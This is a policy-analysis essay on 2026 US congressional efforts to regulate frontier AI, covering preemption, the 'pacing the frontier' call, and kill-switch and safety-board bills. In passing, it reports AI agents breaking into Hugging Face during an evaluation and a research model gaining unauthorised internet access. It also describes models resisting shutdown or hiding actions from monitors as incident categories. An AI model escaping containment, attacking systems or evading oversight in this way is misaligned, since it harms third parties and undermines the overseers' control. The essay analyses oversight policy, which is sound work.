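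The positions of leading Democrats were less clear. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release, according to DLA Piper. Hakeem Jeffries cited Trahan's work in September, but this fell short of an endorsement, since a party leader can take credit for a member's effort without promising votes for the bill. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell opposed preemption if the federal standard was too weak, so she might have accepted a deal, though not necessarily this one.

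Outside groups that worried about AI were also reluctant to support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who found Sanders's ban too drastic, said he appreciated the attempt but thought states should continue to lead. As is usual with a compromise, the bill's opponents felt strongly, while its supporters mostly regarded it as acceptable. Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire", yet described the bill he was sponsoring as "not perfect" and only a first step.

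Both sides also thought they might do better by waiting. The administration was trying, with some success, to weaken state laws without Congress. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it from the Justice Department and from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements." On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's where they conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to do this. A company that can get relief from state laws through a lawsuit or an agency has less reason to accept audits in exchange for that relief.

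Democrats, for their part, had an election coming. If they won the House, they could write the next version of the bill themselves.

### After the election

They did win it, and Trahan soon asked for more. On November 19 she published a new summary that called for "floor preemption", under which the federal bill would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. This would answer Haworth's complaint about a ceiling, but it would also take away most of what companies were getting, since California and New York could each go beyond the federal standard in their own way. Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide whether a state law was "more protective", a question courts could spend years deciding.

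The July bill stalled in committee. The House sent it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced. Both sponsors sit on Energy and Commerce, whose chairman, Brett Guthrie, had promised to keep trying for preemption. But LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still showed no further action in early September, a week before members left to campaign.

Preemption had not become law by another route either. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast reported that the main federal moves against state AI laws over the past year had all come from the executive branch. The annual defense bill was the most plausible vehicle left in the lame-duck session, as it had been a year earlier. But Republicans would still have needed Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats, who were about to control the House, had little reason to give up state laws in December when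 they could negotiate better terms in January. The FRONTIER Act will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes first.

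## The September 2026 call by AI company heads to slow down

For most of 2025 and 2026, Republicans who opposed limits on AI could say they were protecting American companies from rules those companies did not want. That argument became harder to make in September 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown and one of them asked the government to help. The call seemed more likely than any other event in those two years to push a Republican government to restrict AI. A few short voluntary pauses followed, but Congress did not pass a law.

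### From the break-in to the essay

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The same month, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 of them, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They wanted "the option to buy time" if AI began to advance faster than people could understand or control, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

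The wider public began to pay attention in the second week of September, when Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. In social media posts, he accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei conceded that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he thought a more capable group of agents with similar aims could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might take over the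 internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023, when an open letter called for one. He said the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers by studying them. By 2026, he argued, models had become an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong, and an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

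### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's word for the policy was "pacing", which he said "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would check that they had. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company lets a team of outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines how the company trains its models as well as the finished models.
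2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, without waiting for its competitors. Amodei wanted governments to make the other frontier companies do the same.

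After the essay, his company's public policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked more specifically for a national law that would make companies test their frontier models and let the government block the most advanced ones if they turned out to be dangerous, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. She also wanted the government to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China. Her testing law would be stricter than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, under which a company could still release a model after alarming test results. Her law would delay releases, permanently for some models, but companies could continue training.

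An agreement between companies to limit their progress could slow training, but it might be illegal. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, and a joint promise to develop models more slowly could count as such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged the problem and said some kinds of coordination would need government support. The Justice Department could have helped by saying in advance that it would not sue, but only Congress could have given companies a lasting exemption.

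Some people who wanted AI regulated disliked the request for an antitrust exemption, which *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls "a ruse". Suspicion is reasonable, since executives who may lawfully meet to discuss how fast to build could also discuss prices or ways to shut out smaller rivals. But Congress could reduce the danger by limiting the exemption to safety and putting government officials in the meetings.

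### Who agreed, and to what

Sam Altman of OpenAI replied in a post the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Reece 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Altman called employee-like access for independent evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would provide it too. He also told his employees that the company was considering slowing its AI development. OpenAI had already slowed work on one model, Astra, in August because of cybersecurity concerns.

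In his public reply, Altman accepted the evaluators in Amodei's plan, but he did not propose a limit on how fast companies could advance or ask for a law. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and otherwise only repeated his older warnings about AI. Musk also had a commercial tie to Anthropic, a major customer of his data centers.

*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had also publicly backed the call by Saturday night, and it lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as another supporter. But their general support did not commit Google or Microsoft to any particular slowdown. Members of Congress who wanted to act on the call had no text that the companies had jointly endorsed.

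Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, argued against a slowdown two days before the essay and again on September 15, at a San Francisco conference where Amodei repeated his call. Huang's advice was to "run as fast as you can", according to the Guardian, as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who builds large models, so it would probably lose sales if they all slowed down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also disagreed with the call.

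Other critics thought Amodei was trying to protect his own company. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that the essay made the case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was also suspicious of Amodei but wanted more regulation. He agreed that an unrestrained race between companies would produce the worst outcomes, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

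A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would suit the leader. However, Anthropic also offered to let outsiders watch its own training, which would be odd if it only wanted to hold back competitors. Congress could have judged a testing law on its merits without settling Amodei's motives. But suspicion about his motives gave opponents of regulation an easy reply, and they used it within days.

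### The Republican response

President Trump responded on Monday, September 14, with a burst of social media posts. He called the risks a hoax and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He also called himself "the Hoax Buster", and Basu (2026) wrote in *I am the Hoax Buster* that this made the debate starkly personal. Stan (2026) reported in *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears* that Trump also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want the government to regulate them.

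Vice President JD Vance was calmer but no more willing to act. He said Americans should not be scared of AI and called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). This complaint is old and often justified, since large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. But Congress can write rules that apply only to the largest companies, as the most demanding duties in the FRONTIER Act would.

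Trump's more substantial claim, quoted in Roll Call, was that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". He was partly right. In June his administration had forced Anthropic to take its best models off the market for almost three weeks, without any new law. That action stopped a release but left Anthropic free to keep training. It also depended on what the president wanted, and Trump was now saying the danger was invented. A statute could have required officials to act whether or not the president believed the warnings.

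Speaker Johnson answered that the companies could slow down on their own but Congress could not impose a moratorium. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser during the fight over state laws, also replied that companies were free to slow down.

This answer was weak in two ways. Amodei could slow his own company without permission, but an agreement between competitors was legally risky, and he wanted the government's help with that, among other things. Johnson was also rejecting a moratorium, when Amodei had asked only for pacing. Johnson could have opposed a halt to AI development and still held a vote on testing.

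Republican senators were not much more interested. Several told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their weekly policy lunch on September 15. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was about to retire, rejected the word "hoax" but said he wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, so that Congress could then "codify some of them". Senators tried to bring two AI safety bills to the floor that month, but objections stopped both.

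Johnson also said that he and Trump were "summoning" the heads of AI companies to the White House. The White House announced an accord with them on September 29.

### Why this shock did not work like earlier ones

The House had little time to act before the midterms. Amodei published his essay on a Saturday, and the House left to campaign the following Wednesday. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had compared the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, a walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

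But Congress can act quickly before an election if its leaders want to. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes two crises in which Republican presidents worked with Democrats in Congress. In 2008, George W. Bush's administration asked for money to rescue the banks, and Bush signed the bill about two weeks later, on October 3, a month before a presidential election. In March 2020, the Senate passed a huge pandemic relief bill 96–0, and Trump signed it two days later.

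In 2008 and 2020, the president wanted a law, and the damage was already visible in falling markets or full hospitals. In September 2026, the president opposed one, and the Hugging Face attack had done little damage. Most of what Amodei feared was still 6 to 12 months away, and a forecast is much easier to dismiss as a hoax than a bank failure is. The 2008 and 2020 laws also gave out money, while a law to slow AI would have restricted a fast-growing industry.

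The episode is therefore good evidence that support from company heads was not enough to change Republican policy, but weaker evidence about what a worse attack would have done. An attack that shut down hospitals or emptied bank accounts would have been much harder for Trump to dismiss, and might have persuaded some Republicans to vote against his wishes.

### The China argument

Johnson's main objection to a moratorium was that the United States would lose its edge over China. Other officials made the same point in stronger terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. The argument has three steps:

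1. An American limit binds only American companies.
2. China does not adopt a limit of its own.
3. Chinese developers catch up and pull ahead, which puts the United States in danger.

#### Does an American limit bind only American companies?

This is mostly true of a limit on training. Congress cannot limit the size of the models that Chinese companies train, though it could ban the sale of untested Chinese models in the United States.

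American law affects China through chip controls. Anthropic has published a scenario for 2028 in which Chinese companies catch up with American ones and even overtake them because American officials leave loopholes in the controls on computing power. In that scenario, the United States loses its lead by supplying its rival, without any safety law. Heck's two requests fit together because tighter chip controls could make up for some of the lead lost to testing. A law that only restricted American companies would be much easier to attack than one that also tightened chip controls.

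#### Would China follow?

The United States and China did at least discuss AI guardrails at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, and they planned a set of best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that Bessent thought China was interested because the United States was ahead.

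On September 20 Bessent went further and proposed a system for the United States and China to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not said whether it would accept and that the talks left out controls on chip exports.

Neither idea would slow AI development, so these talks are poor evidence that China would accept a limit. They are also poor evidence that it would refuse one, because the US government dismisses a slowdown at home and is unlikely to propose one to China. Johnson treated China's refusal as certain, but it would depend partly on what the United States offered.

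In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project argue that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate (Lifland, 2026). If the talks failed, American companies would resume work as slowly as they could without falling behind. But China could stretch out the talks while its developers caught up, or it might see a joint freeze as a way to keep it behind. Any deal would also need a way to check for secret training, which Amodei counts among the main difficulties.

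#### How much of a lead is there to lose?

Republicans used the China argument against Amodei, which is odd because he largely accepted it. He wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and could let China "militarily dominate democracies" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He proposed slowing down only by as much as the lead over China allowed.

That lead seems to be a matter of months. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reports a larger gap in cybersecurity. These estimates leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released, so the real lead may be longer.

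A simple calculation shows what a lead of this size could buy. Suppose Chinese developers keep their present pace while American companies slow down. The time until China draws level is the lead divided by the share of progress that the Americans give up:

| American pace | With a 3-month lead | With a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of normal | 12 months | 28 months |
| Half of normal | 6 months | 14 months |
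| Complete halt | 3 months | 7 months |

In every case, American companies have given up exactly three or seven months of progress by the time China catches up. Slowing gently spreads the delay over a longer period without increasing it. So if China does not slow down too, Amodei's rule gives three to seven months on these estimates, not the extra year or two he hoped for. To get that long, he would need either a longer lead, perhaps through chip controls, or an agreement with China.

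Lifland makes a similar objection but thinks the gap is much wider. His group thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead.

The calculation is probably too pessimistic in one respect. Chinese developers learn from American models and published research, so they would have less to copy and would take longer to catch up if American companies slowed down. Pulling ahead would be even harder, because they would then have nobody to copy.

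Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a small lead would matter much. A country with better chatbots can still lag in manufacturing, and AI-guided drones still need minerals, engineers and supply chains. By the estimates he cites, the United States also has more than ten times as many data centers as China. As he points out, Amodei doesn't explain how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. Cyberattacks are the most worrying exception, because software can spread without factories, and Bauschard agrees that a large advantage there would be serious.

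He also warns that a very large American lead could be dangerous. If Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage, they might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects while they still could.

#### What the argument rules out

The China argument is strong against a long halt that applies only to the United States. A one-year ban on training large models would last longer than the U.S. lead on either estimate. The argument is much weaker against a law that delays each release by two weeks for testing, since companies could keep training while they waited. It hardly applies to disclosure requirements.

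It also does not support what Johnson and Sacks told the companies. If slowing down would give China the lead, it would do so whether Congress ordered it or the companies chose it. An official who expected this should have urged Amodei and Altman not to slow down, as Huang did.

### The pauses that followed

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, as the company later explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The pause ended once OpenAI had tightened its containment, so it probably had little to do with Altman's promise to pace the frontier. The public debate may still have made the company more cautious.

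Anthropic's delay came closer to what Amodei had described. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that the company would put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

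The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits. The effect is probably so small because the delay applies to one training run at one company. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue, as does the work of its competitors, any of which might build a dangerous model first. Lifland called the new essay "a step in the right direction" but said it did not go far enough.

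If the estimate is roughly right, it is a good argument against leaving the slowdown to individual companies. By waiting six weeks on its own, Anthropic falls behind its rivals but delays dangerous capabilities by only a few days. A law requiring every frontier developer to wait six weeks would probably delay those capabilities by much more, and no company would fall behind its American rivals.

Amodei's second essay, published almost four weeks after the midterms, asked for more from Congress. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses principles for legislation that include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a speed limit meant to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself. In law, the speed limit would probably be a training limit, which is stricter than the testing law Heck had requested in September.

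## Two safety bills blocked on the Senate floor

In September 2026, two senators tried to pass AI safety bills by unanimous consent, the Senate's quickest way to pass a bill, which any one senator can block by objecting. On September 16, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought to pass a bill requiring kill switches in advanced AI models, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. On September 29, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

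Neither bill would have slowed AI much at first. Kennedy's would have delayed nothing, and Warner's would have delayed a release by at most 45 days, unless the new board set strict standards. Senate leaders were privately negotiating a third bill that might have gone further, but they never agreed on it.

### Kennedy's kill switch

Kennedy told the Senate that if a company wants to sell an advanced AI model in the United States, "it has got to have a kill switch". Under his AI Emergency Button Act, the developer, not the federal government, would decide when to use the switch, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Kennedy was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. He warned that, in the worst case, a model could end up beyond effective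 human control.

Leaving the decision to companies probably made the bill easier for Republicans to accept, but it also made the bill weak. A company that runs a model on its own computers can already turn them off, but it has a strong reason not to. If it earns $10 billion a year from the model, it loses about $27 million each day the model is down.

A kill switch also helps only once someone knows there is a problem. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' breach, and even a perfect switch would have made no difference during that time. If a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot switch off the copies that other people run on their own machines. Kennedy's rule is about selling models, so read literally, it might not cover models that developers give away.

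Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He thought an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. The next day he told reporters it would be "crazy" for senators to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the floor, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

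The example about doctors is weaker than it sounds because the company that sells the underlying model would build the switch, and a clear definition of "advanced" could exclude most medical software. Paul's worry makes more sense if someone uses the switch. A hospital that relies on a large company's model to check prescriptions would lose that check when the company shut the model down, perhaps without warning.

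Paul offered to create a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused because he thought another study could mean more delay. Congress had studied AI before. Fox News reported that Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate in 2023, had brought lawmakers and technology executives together to outline a plan for AI, and that Congress had added no guardrails since.

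But Paul was right that Kennedy was moving fast. On September 15 Stanciuc described the kill switch measure as one Kennedy planned to introduce, and a day later Kennedy asked the whole Senate to pass it.

### A House bill with a government switch

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, was a more detailed kill switch bill that would let the government order a shutdown. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, backed it. Lieu introduced it on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act.

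The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations, close to the 10^26 threshold in other bills. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million will buy more operations, so the threshold measured in operations will rise. That would keep ordinary models exempt, but it would also exempt a dangerous model trained with less than $100 million of computing. The homeland security secretary would have to update the definitions every year, which could fix this problem.

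To be covered, a company would also have to offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and to have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These conditions largely address Paul's complaint about small medical software firms. But a startup that launched its first model in January 2027 and earned billions from it that year would not be covered until January 2028, unless the secretary changed the definition. A model that a company used only internally might also be exempt, because it would bring in no outside revenue.

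Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop a model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the model down completely.

They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. This includes unintended model behavior that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage. A model that interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal its developer did not intend would also count, even if it hurt no one. Current models often do things their developers did not intend, so an official who wanted to find an incident probably could.

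Once the secretary determined that an incident had occurred, the department could order the company to respond in a way "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, which might mean shutting the model down. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could then go to a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

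The Lieu–Moran power is narrower than the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act because the secretary could act only after an incident, not on a forecast of one. But it is broader in that the bill sets no end date for an order, while orders under the FRONTIER Act would expire unless the government renewed them. Neither kill switch bill limits training. The actions listed in the Lieu–Moran bill are for stopping a finished model, and a company whose product was offline could go on training the next one.

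A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. A company that earned more than that from the model would lose more by shutting it down than by paying the maximum fine, so the fine would not be enough to make the largest developers obey. However, the secretary could ask the attorney general to sue, and a judge could order the company to comply.

It is unclear whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. It excludes anything a model does during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, so OpenAI could have argued that the whole episode was a test. The better reading is probably that a test ends when the agents start attacking a real company, but the bill should have made this explicit.

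Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI supported this bill, though he did not endorse Sanders's ban or the Obernolte–Trahan draft. He said in a release from Rep. Lieu's office that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Lieu urged colleagues to support the bill on September 15, but House members left the next day to campaign.

### Warner's safety board

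Warner asked for unanimous consent on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which was so new that it had no number. Roll Call reported its main terms:

- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls for AI developers.
- Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place.
- They would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before releasing it.
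- They would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

The reporting deadline is fairly loose. Lieu and Moran would allow 15 days, as California already does, and the FRONTIER Act would allow only 72 hours for any serious incident. The 45-day waiting period is stricter than anything in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which has no waiting period.

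Warner had already written another AI safety bill, the Secure A.I. Development Act. It would make developers register their frontier models and give the National Security Agency the weights at least 21 days before release, or face fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). His September bill more than doubled the notice period but replaced the agency with a civilian board. The civilian board may have made the bill more acceptable to people who, like Lori Trahan, wanted AI oversight to happen in public.

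Warner told the Senate that his request was "as pared down as possible". He said he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress could do nothing. If Congress got safety wrong, he said, its work on jobs, liability and national security might not matter. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and cosponsor, asked whether the public should trust companies "rolling toward the biggest IPOs in human history" to put safety ahead of their share price. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said the bill could be part of a broader approach to keeping AI under control.

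### What a 45-day wait would do

The effect of the 45-day rule depends on how much work a company still has to do when it gives the board access to the model. If a developer finishes training a model on March 1 and gives the board access the same day, the earliest legal release date is April 15.

| The company's own testing after March 1 | Planned release | Actual release | Delay caused by the law |
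|---|---|---|---|
| None | March 1 | April 15 | 45 days |
| 20 days | March 21 | April 15 | 25 days |
| 45 days | April 15 | April 15 | None |
| 60 days | April 30 | April 30 | None |

A careful company would lose nothing, because the board could examine the model while the company ran its own tests. The rule would delay only companies that planned to release a model within 45 days. A safety regulator should worry most about those companies, although some might be making small changes to a model they had already tested thoroughly.

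A company that planned to release models on January 1, April 1 and July 1 might have to wait until mid-February, mid-May and mid-August. Each model would arrive up to 45 days late, but the delays would not accumulate. The company would still release a model every three months, and it could keep training during the wait.

The effect of the 45-day wait would depend a lot on what counts as a new model. Developers often adjust a model until shortly before launch. If an adjustment on April 10 restarted the clock, the developer in the example could not release the model until May 25. A company that found a dangerous flaw in a model it was already selling should not have to wait 45 days to release the corrected version. The board could solve this by exempting small updates, but companies would then have a reason to describe large updates as small.

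Under the terms Roll Call reported, a developer would have to let the board examine a model, and the board would have 45 days to find problems. Access alone would not let the board keep a model off the market if it found a serious problem. That power would most likely come from the enforceable standards. A lenient board might require little more than locked server rooms and a written safety plan, while a strict one might prohibit the release of any model that helps people make biological weapons, a standard some models might never meet. The standards could have slowed AI much more than the 45-day rule, which attracted attention because it is easy to understand.

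### Cruz's reasons

Cruz objected that Warner's bill gave the safety board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the growing number of state AI laws, the condition that had divided the parties over the FRONTIER Act. He described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and said Congress must not legislate on it "hastily or in a closed manner".

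The objection about authority is reasonable. A board that writes its own standards and can enforce them has a lot of power over an industry, particularly if the bill doesn't say how strict the standards may be. Requiring the government to convince a judge before it stops a release would protect companies from an official with a grudge, but it would also take time, which matters if a model is about to cause harm. The Lieu–Moran bill avoids that delay by making companies obey first and go to court afterwards.

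The China objection is weaker. In a PBS News interview, *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), Warner had already argued that the country could make AI safer without losing the race. A 45-day delay is half of the three-month lead that Raschka estimated for the best publicly available American models. But only a company that had finished testing would be delayed the full 45 days, and the delay would not affect what American companies could build or use internally.

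Cruz was right that Warner was asking for a lot in very little time. Warner's bill had no number and had not had a hearing, and few senators can have read it closely. But the argument is less convincing coming from Cruz, who as chairman of the Commerce Committee could have started a slower process by scheduling hearings and a markup on AI safety at any time since January 2025. When he objected to Warner's bill, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill had been in his committee for exactly a year.

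### How much one objection proves

*John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) called that day's failed effort the latest of several attempts in Congress to advance AI legislation. "Killed" is too strong, because an objection only stops a bill from passing by unanimous consent. The majority leader could have brought up Kennedy's bill the next morning under the ordinary rules.

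An objection also reveals very little about the other 99 senators. Paul could have stopped Kennedy's bill whether all 99 supported it or 60 opposed it. He often objects to bills that most of his party supports, so his objection is weak evidence of what Republicans thought. Cruz's is better evidence, because he chaired the committee responsible for AI and was working with the majority leader on his own bill.

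Kennedy's own account is more useful than either, because he had good reason to exaggerate his party's support but instead told Fox News, "There's no appetite in my caucus to do anything."

By the ordinary route, the majority leader overcomes a filibuster by filing a motion to end debate, which senators vote on two days later and which needs 60 votes. Opponents can then use up to 30 more hours of debate. They can make the Senate do this twice, once to take up the bill and once to finish it, so a single determined opponent can make a popular bill take a week or more. The leader has to decide that the bill is worth that much of the Senate's time.

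There was just about enough time for Kennedy's bill, since the Senate stayed in Washington for roughly two more weeks. Warner made his request in the last week before the recess, when only unanimous consent could have worked. Thune did not offer floor time for either bill. His deputy, John Barrasso, cited the tight schedule and other priorities, according to Roll Call.

Either bill would have needed at least 13 Republican votes to end debate, assuming every Democrat supported it. Kennedy would have supplied one, and it isn't clear he could have found 12 more. But the kill-switch bill, which left the switch under the companies' own control, was about the mildest AI bill on offer, and a Republican could have voted for it without putting any federal official in charge of AI. Only Democrats spoke for Warner's bill on the floor, and it would have been much harder to pass.

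Even a successful request would not have produced a law before the midterms. The House left on the day Kennedy made his request, and its leaders, who opposed a vote on AI, were not going to call it back for his bill. Warner and Kennedy presumably knew this, but asking for unanimous consent let them explain their bills on the floor and made an opponent object in public, which is often why senators make requests that are likely to fail.

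The shortcut did work for less controversial subjects. Two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate at about the same time (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

### The bill that leaders were negotiating

The talks between Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Cruz had a better chance of producing a law than anything Kennedy or Warner did on the floor. Thune could schedule a vote, Cruz could hold a markup, and Klobuchar could bring some Democratic votes. No other AI safety bill had all three kinds of support. Thune and Klobuchar had also worked together in the previous Congress on an AI innovation and accountability bill, which got out of committee but never became law.

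For a few days in September, the talks seemed to be going well. On September 10, Gold reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). The next day, Gold described a dispute over how far the bill should go, but still considered the bill the most likely way for Congress to act on AI that year (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026).

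The negotiators did not release a text, but a Senate aide and a lobbyist described a draft, almost certainly from these talks, in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a "duty of care") and let the commerce secretary demand proof that they were doing so. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the government could also block unsafe models, and the law would override state AI laws.

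If that description is accurate, the Senate's Republican leader was discussing a stronger restriction than the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because the government could stop a release even if the developer cooperated. The delay could be permanent for a model that never became safe enough. This is the best evidence that some senior Republicans might have accepted a real delay in releasing models in exchange for preemption.

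It is still fairly weak evidence. Negotiators often discuss ideas that they later drop, and the people describing this one were anonymous. The power to block models may also have been a Democratic demand that Thune and Cruz had not accepted. Two weeks later, Cruz told the Senate that Warner's bill gave the Commerce Department too much authority, which seems to conflict with letting the same department decide which models are safe. His remark about independent judges suggests one way to reconcile the two positions, which is to let Commerce ask a judge to block a model.

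Thune told reporters on September 15 that the bill was the "right approach" but that he did not know whether it would get "any traction" with everything else going on. Cruz said his committee was working hard on a possible markup, which would depend on whether the two parties could agree.

The talks were at a standstill by September 29, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the committee would not act before the election, and it was no longer clear that senators would even introduce a bill by then. Cruz said he was frustrated that "any markup would have to be during a lame duck." He objected to Warner's bill the same day, partly on the grounds that he was still working on a better one.

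Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had given the negotiators feedback in the past but was not taking part by mid-September, which was a serious problem for the talks. She opposed a light-touch approach, and on the Senate floor she asked her colleagues to reject the idea that "the industry can do what it wants". Cruz could have moved a bill through his committee with Republican votes alone, but on the floor it would have needed at least seven Democrats, and many of them would have looked to Cantwell for guidance before agreeing to a deal that gave up state laws.

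The negotiators had only about three weeks between the first reports of progress and the recess, which made a deal harder to reach. It would have been difficult even with more time, because a bill weak enough for Trump to sign might have lost Cantwell's support, and a power to block models might have lost the support of most Republicans.

### The lame duck

Few senators had expected a law before the midterms. Before making his request, Kennedy told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill would "certainly" be impossible before the election and "likely" impossible in the lame-duck session. He was presumably referring to more ambitious bills, because he had presented his kill switch as the one idea that might be doable in the near term.

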